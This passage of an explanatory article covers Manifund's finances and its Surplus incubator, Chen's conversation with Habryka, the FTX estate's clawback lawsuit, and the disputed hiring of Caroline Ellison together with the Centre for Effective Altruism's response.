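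Surplus strongly prefers companies to charities. It is open to giving a committed nonprofit a grant, but says "we'll try to argue you out of this". Chen's main reason is that a company quickly finds out whether anyone wants what it makes. He also expects very large donations from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and points out that charities can use this money to buy services from companies or invest in them. The $100 billion market mentioned in the announcement is better read as a slogan than as an estimate.

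A reader pointed out that about half of the examples in the announcement are nonprofits or close to it, and asked how such ideas could become businesses. Chen has also expressed doubts. In a comment about Mox, he wrote that AI safety founders seemed underserved but that it was hard to tell which companies were well placed to help with AI safety. He thought one fund for such startups had mostly moved to biosecurity, perhaps for this reason, and he knew of other investors who were closing. Surplus avoids some of this difficulty by listing a broad range of areas, where most of the tools could have customers outside AI safety.

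Shortly before the launch, Chen had raised none of the $1 million to $2 million he wanted, and he said he would "empty my coffers" if he had to. By July he had raised $1.5 million, interviewed 20 founders and begun sending out acceptances. Public sources do not make clear who joined the first cohort or how the demo day went.

### Chen and Habryka on funding and incubating projects

Chen made the remark about his coffers in a conversation with Oliver Habryka. He published the conversation with a warning that an AI had edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what a speaker meant. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the online forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. An early draft of the Surplus website listed Lightcone as a co-organiser and advertised office hours with Habryka, but the announcement listed only Manifund and Mox.

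Public-facing content was the part of Surplus that Habryka understood least. He had worked on *AI 2027* and said it had earned nothing. Chen accepted that this category would be the hardest to make money from. He suggested that groups like 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, could charge employers for each person they place. Habryka replied that 80,000 Hours exists to tell people where they can do the most good, and the best job may not be with an employer that pays the fee. Chen saw the danger of sending everyone to the frontier labs but thought organisations have to capture some of the value they create. Habryka's objection is hard to answer, since career advice is of little use if people stop trusting it.

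They also differed over what to offer founders. Chen wanted one standard deal, partly because he hates negotiating, while Habryka thought experienced founders might need better terms. Habryka also wondered how committed altruists, ambitious startup founders and people who mainly want to get rich would work together. Chen had no good answer and hoped to find ten people who combined several of these traits.

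Habryka has advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never built anything of the kind themselves. He made an exception for Chen and praised his work on Manifold and Manifund. But he questioned Chen's habit of treating safety research as direct work and projects like theirs as support for it. He said that researchers need somewhere to publish and argue, so running LessWrong is at least as direct as doing the research. Chen said he could see the point.

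Chen and Habryka agreed that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund, which is one reason Chen likes regranting. Habryka wanted to build on the S-process, a system he had helped create for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank the projects they would support, software calculates where the next million dollars would go, and donors can check the reasoning and the result before deciding how much to give. Chen's ideal was closer to venture capital. Donors would back several funds and later give more to those whose projects had turned out well, though those results may take years to appear.

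Habryka's plan became *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that charges 5% on top of grants, with 2% going to the evaluators and 3% to the platform. Chen has welcomed it but asked how Lightcone chooses the evaluators. He thought it reasonable to complain that too many of them shared the outlook of Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group.

Near the end, Chen asked Habryka for a criticism. Habryka said Chen was not careful enough about people, and that he could imagine Chen taking a liking to some "crazy sociopath". He worried that an incubator would help some founders who make the world worse, and that those founders would then resist any honest discussion of the harm. Chen thanked him and did not argue. He told Habryka that his public fight with Scott Alexander that year had seemed "really dumb", but that he had learned a lot from some of Habryka's other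 fights.

### How the parts pay for each other

Manifund started Mox with $300,000 and had put in about $500,000 by the 2026 appeal, more than the $300,000 that the appeal lists from outside grants. It also runs Surplus, which gives Mox a programme to host. When a donor pays for an investment in a startup, Manifund holds the stake on the donor's behalf. If the company later sells for a profit, the donor has more to give away, so a successful startup would not necessarily make Manifund richer.

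Tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* show total assets of $1.8 million in 2024. Chen estimated in 2026 that Manifund held $6 million to $8 million, depending on how one counts. Most of it was in donors' accounts or set aside for projects such as Frame. Only about $400,000 was unrestricted, enough to fund everything Manifund runs for three to six months. He said this was mainly because of the cost of Mox.

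His estimate implies that Manifund was using up $67,000 to $133,000 a month. Mox was losing about $30,000 a month in early 2026, so either Mox's losses had grown or Manifund's other costs were higher than his explanation suggests. Even at $30,000 a month, Mox would lose $360,000 a year, more than Manifund's fee on donations would bring in. Chen says he has never taken a salary from Manifund, which keeps costs down but would make him expensive to replace.

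Habryka's platform recommended $813,000 for Mox in its first round. By Chen's reading, the whole recommendation came from one evaluator, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. If the money arrives in full, it would cover a loss of $30,000 a month for more than two years.

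## The FTX lawsuit and the hiring of Caroline Ellison

Like Mox, a lawsuit from FTX's bankruptcy estate threatens Manifund's reserves. The estate sued in November 2024 to recover money that the Future Fund had paid to Manifold. In the summer of 2026, with the suit still open, Chen hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research, and had gone to prison for fraud.

### The clawback suit

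On 8 November 2024, four FTX group companies filed a complaint against Manifold Markets in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware. OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024) lists it as a claim for $508,000 in "fraudulent transfers". One plaintiff was Alameda Research Ltd., part of the business Ellison used to run.

The suit was one of more than thirty that the estate filed within a few days, according to Molly White's *Not just one bad apple*. The defendants included rival exchanges, political groups and charities. Bankruptcy law generally gives an estate two years to bring such claims, and FTX had gone bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The suits against charities shared a standard passage alleging that "very few of FTX Philanthropy's donations directly benefitted the needy" and that the largest went to associates of FTX insiders in EA. This does not describe Manifold's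 grant well, since GiveWell received more of it than anyone else.

In a federal claim of this kind, the estate has to show that FTX made the payment in the two years before its bankruptcy. It must also show either that FTX meant to cheat or delay its creditors, or that FTX was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. It doesn't need to prove that the money was wasted or that Manifold did anything dishonest. The Future Fund made its grant in spring 2022, within the two-year period. White quotes the estate's argument in another suit that FTX was certainly "balance-sheet insolvent by early 2021". The charity and the company are in very different positions on whether FTX got reasonably equivalent value.

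Of the $508,000, $500,000 was a grant for the mana donation programme, and it is unclear what the other $8,000 was. Manifold applied for the grant in March 2022 and then set up the charity to receive it, which may be why the estate first sued the company. The grant was a gift, so FTX got nothing back that its creditors could use. Bankruptcy law protects some charitable donations by individuals, but not those by companies. The first recipient of a gift usually can't avoid liability by showing that it has since passed the money on in good faith.

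According to *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026), the estate added Manifold for Charity as a defendant in July 2025 and raised its demand to "no less than $1,508,000". The extra million matches the Future Fund's investment in the company. FTX received a SAFE for that investment, the same kind of contract for future shares that Surplus now uses. Chen has written that the first $250,000 came at a valuation cap of $10 million, and that the other $750,000 depended on Manifold raising as much from other investors. If those investors paid a similar price, the company has good evidence that FTX got fair value.

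Piancey treats the company and the charity as one organisation, which makes Manifund's problem look bigger than it may be. It is unclear how the estate divides its demand between them. If the million concerns only the company, the charity could lose about $508,000, which is still more than its unrestricted reserves. The charity may also be able to argue that the claim against it came too late, since the estate added it to the suit eight months after the usual deadline. Courts sometimes allow late additions when a plaintiff has sued the wrong party by mistake.

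### Chen's account of the grant

Chen says Manifund gave most of the grant to charities and offered to return the rest to the estate. He has not said publicly when it made the offer or how much was left.

In July 2023, eight months after FTX collapsed, Manifund still had roughly $380,000 of the grant to spend. The public knew by then that FTX had misused its customers' money. If Manifund has since given away most of the grant, at least $130,000 went out after July 2023. The money went to charity and not to Chen, but he would be in a stronger position, morally and probably legally, if he had frozen the programme and waited for the estate.

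Other recipients have settled. Chen wrote on the EA Forum that Lightcone received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund, eventually returned about $1.7 million, and spent perhaps $600,000 on legal fees. A settlement in the same proportion would cost Manifund about $200,000 for the charity grant, or half its reserves, before legal fees.

The estate has also opposed a gift to the charity from Ross Rheingans-Yoo, whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's giving. Rheingans-Yoo wanted $650,000 of the bonus FTX owed him to go to Manifold for Charity. He called the estate's opposition a "vendetta", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). The estate lost in January 2026 and said it would appeal. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) names another nonprofit, 1Day Sooner, as the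 recipient, so it is unclear what Manifund would receive.

The main suit remained unresolved in autumn 2026. Chen expected it to last for months at least.

### How Ellison came to work at Manifund

Ellison pleaded guilty to seven charges in December 2022, including fraud and conspiracy, and became a key witness against Bankman-Fried. She told the court that he had directed her to use FTX customers' money to meet Alameda's obligations. According to *The Altruists* (Ghosh, 2026), she received a two-year sentence in September 2024, served around 14 months, and left federal custody on 21 January 2026. She then began three years of supervised release.

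Chen had liked Ellison's blog and other writing, and he invited her to Manifest 2026 to meet her. She came to his booth at the festival's night market and asked about joining his team. She began a work trial on 13 July and went full-time on 10 August. During this time she supported Manifund's users and published her work under the name "Carol". On 19 August the crypto news site Protos reported that she had received a five-year trading ban, but Manifund's users had no way of knowing that she was the person answering their questions.

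Chen revealed Ellison's identity on 11 September. In the announcement, Chen and Carol explain why he considered hiring her. He felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund for its early support. He remained conflicted about FTX, because he still admired much about the company and its people, but its collapse had harmed its users, including him, and the EA movement. He also believed in redemption, and pointed out that Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to get creditors their money back, and served her sentence.

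Chen's reasons for hiring Ellison were more practical. Manifund was short of capable people, and she knew about finance and managing systems, though he admitted that her expertise in finance might sound like a joke given how FTX ended. She had already built a tool that checked Manifund's records and found several wrongly registered transactions, in the five- to six-figure range. Chen also found her kind, humble and hardworking, and said they agreed about many of the problems in philanthropy.

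Chen apologised for the pseudonym, which he called a "minor deception", but said he still thought it had been right because famous people fairly commonly work under other names. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why some people would not want to work with her. She had not wanted a public announcement during her trial period in case Manifund let her go a month later. That is a fair reason for silence until 10 August, but it does not explain the silence over the following month, when she already had the job.

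### The objections

The first replies were harsh. Cate Hall wrote under the announcement that the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would probably hurt the reputation of many EA organisations besides Manifund, though they had no say in the hire.

Chen later replied to a similar complaint that Manifund was only "a minor player". He roughly estimated that it moved about $10 million in a year when EA as a whole moved between $1 billion and $10 billion. This is true, but it doesn't address why people were worried. Ellison is famous, and few readers outside EA would know or care how small her employer is. In November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) opened with a photograph of her leaving court, though the article was mostly about Coefficient Giving and AI safety. The caption said that Manifund had hired a "convicted fraudster" despite considerable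 uproar. The article's argument doesn't depend on her, but the photograph and caption are the kind of damage Hall had predicted.

Another commenter, Electrace, said that most of Chen's reasons were personal. Chen had liked Ellison's writing, felt a debt and wanted to help her redeem herself, and Electrace did not consider any of these a business reason to hire someone. Electrace also said that building the checking tool was the least one should expect from a person in that job, especially with AI coding agents to help, and asked whether Chen had advertised the position on the usual EA job boards or had other candidates.

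Chen conceded on the EA Forum that he might have "really botched the writeup". He explained that the debt made him willing to consider an unpopular person with a conviction, when many employers would have refused at once. He said he hired her because of the interview, the work trial, his view of her skills and Manifund's shortage of staff. The distinction is reasonable, and a paid four-week trial is better evidence than most employers get. But a trial of one candidate can show that she is good enough without showing that she was the best person available, which is what Electrace had asked about.

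The secrecy was a bigger problem for Manifund than it would have been for most charities, because Chen has made openness one of its main selling points. People who wrote to "Carol" about their grants and donations did not know they were dealing with Ellison, so they could not decide whether they minded. Chen's public pledge about Ellison's blogging was also deceptive. When a reader brought it up, he called it "kind of a joke, and a bit of misdirection". He did like her blogging and hoped to see more, but neither of them had ever intended her to take a donation from him.

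Piancey saw nothing wrong with hiring a criminal whom one believes to be reformed, but thought it looked bad to hire "a friend you're indebted to" while withholding money from FTX's creditors. "Friend" seems wrong, since Chen had invited Ellison to a festival in order to meet her, and his debt was to the Future Fund, not to her. The lawsuit also creates a more practical difficulty, because Manifund now employs someone who could be a witness against it. The estate may have to prove what FTX's leaders intended and whether the group was insolvent, and few people know more about that than Ellison.

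One critic compared the hire to Chen's decision to invite Richard Hanania to Manifest. Chen had not noticed the parallel but was glad to discuss it, because he felt "somewhat vindicated" about Hanania. He said that since the invitation, Hanania had backed EA causes such as shrimp welfare, defended immigration, condemned racism and criticised many of Trump's actions, though some of his posts were still distasteful. Chen did not claim much credit for the change. Even if he was right about Hanania, the two cases differ because a festival guest does not have access to the accounts. The comparison fits better with Habryka's criticism a few months earlier that Chen was not careful enough about people.

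### The case for giving her the job

Both sides accept part of Chen's argument. Ellison pleaded guilty, testified and went to prison, and a person who has done that has to be able to work somewhere. Even her most prominent critic in EA said he believed in second chances.

Ellison's work was also more valuable than Electrace suggested. Perhaps any competent person could have built the checking tool, but nobody at Manifund had done so before she came, and the errors it found were large for such a small charity. Chen had been running Manifund alone, so an experienced person who wanted the job and found five-figure mistakes in her first weeks was worth a lot to it.

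Manifund is also easier to check than most employers because its code, transactions and finances are public. Chen invited readers to look through Ellison's code changes and her comments on the site. If she has to earn trust by doing honest work in public, Manifund is a plausible place to do it.

Somebody has to check Ellison's work, and in an organisation of two, the only colleague who can is Chen, who also has a website, a venue and an incubator to look after. He wrote that both of them would be "extremely motivated" not to repeat FTX's mistakes. They surely are, but banks and charities divide up the handling of money so that no single person can both move it and record it, rather than relying on motivation. Manifund barely has enough people to do that.

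### The Centre for Effective Altruism's response

On 12 September, the day after the announcement, Chen wrote on X that hiring Ellison "might be lights out for Manifund", though he hoped not. According to Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, he also admitted that it "could blow up quite badly".

The most important response came from Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA's main conferences. He wrote that CEA would be "refraining from giving Manifund a platform through our programs for the foreseeable future", and gave recruiting booths at its events as an example. The decision applies only to CEA's own programs, and CEA has no power to ban Manifund from EA as a whole. Robinson stressed that nobody runs EA and that Manifund can hire whom it likes.

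Robinson had taken over the American arm of Effective Ventures, an umbrella body for EA charities, to lead it through the FTX crisis. He wrote that tens of millions of dollars and years of people's work had been lost. He concluded that the community had trusted people too easily and too fast, and he feared Manifund was doing it again. He had once briefly managed Coefficient Giving's programme on criminal justice reform, and he did not want to write Ellison off. But he thought she had not earned a job with real influence over charitable money within months of finishing a prison sentence for financial crime. CEA would turn down any applicant for a finance job who had a recent fraud conviction, whatever the effect on its reputation. He also faulted Ellison for taking a role she should have known would hurt others.

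This argument is stronger than the one about bad publicity because it would hold even without press coverage. Its weakness is that Robinson does not say what Ellison would have to do to be trusted again, or for how long. He suggests only that she use her skills outside finance and philanthropy.

Chen thanked Robinson for speaking up, called CEA's actions "entirely reasonable", apologised for making life harder for its staff, and said he hoped that he and Ellison could regain its trust.

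### Whether to return the FTX money

The argument about Ellison soon extended to the $500,000. After one critic on the EA Forum listed options for dealing with the lawsuit, Chen replied that he was mostly considering a large personal donation to Manifund to help resolve it. He was open to one of the critic's options if it let Manifund work with Ellison in a role "endorsed by the community and the world". But he worried that most people would still not want to work with Manifund even if it returned the full amount.

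He also asked why the full $500,000 mattered so much to the critic, and whether Manifund would still have to pay the rest if the estate agreed to settle for less. Manifund would have no legal obligation to do so, but paying the full sum would better show that it does not want to benefit from FTX's fraud, particularly since most of the money was unspent when the fraud came out. Neither payment would address Robinson's objection, which was to Ellison's job and not to the grant.

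Chen used Manifold to run a poll on the question after failing to set one up on the EA Forum. He also offered to send the critic a private letter about the situation if the critic agreed to check with him before sharing it. The offer was unusual for someone who thinks almost nothing should be private, though a defendant in a lawsuit has good reason to be careful about what he publishes.

Manifund was still running in late November 2026, and its team page still listed Ellison. Ghosh and Jacobin both reported on 23 November that she had been hired, and neither mentioned a departure. How long she will stay is less certain, since Chen has said any arrangement also depends on her plans.
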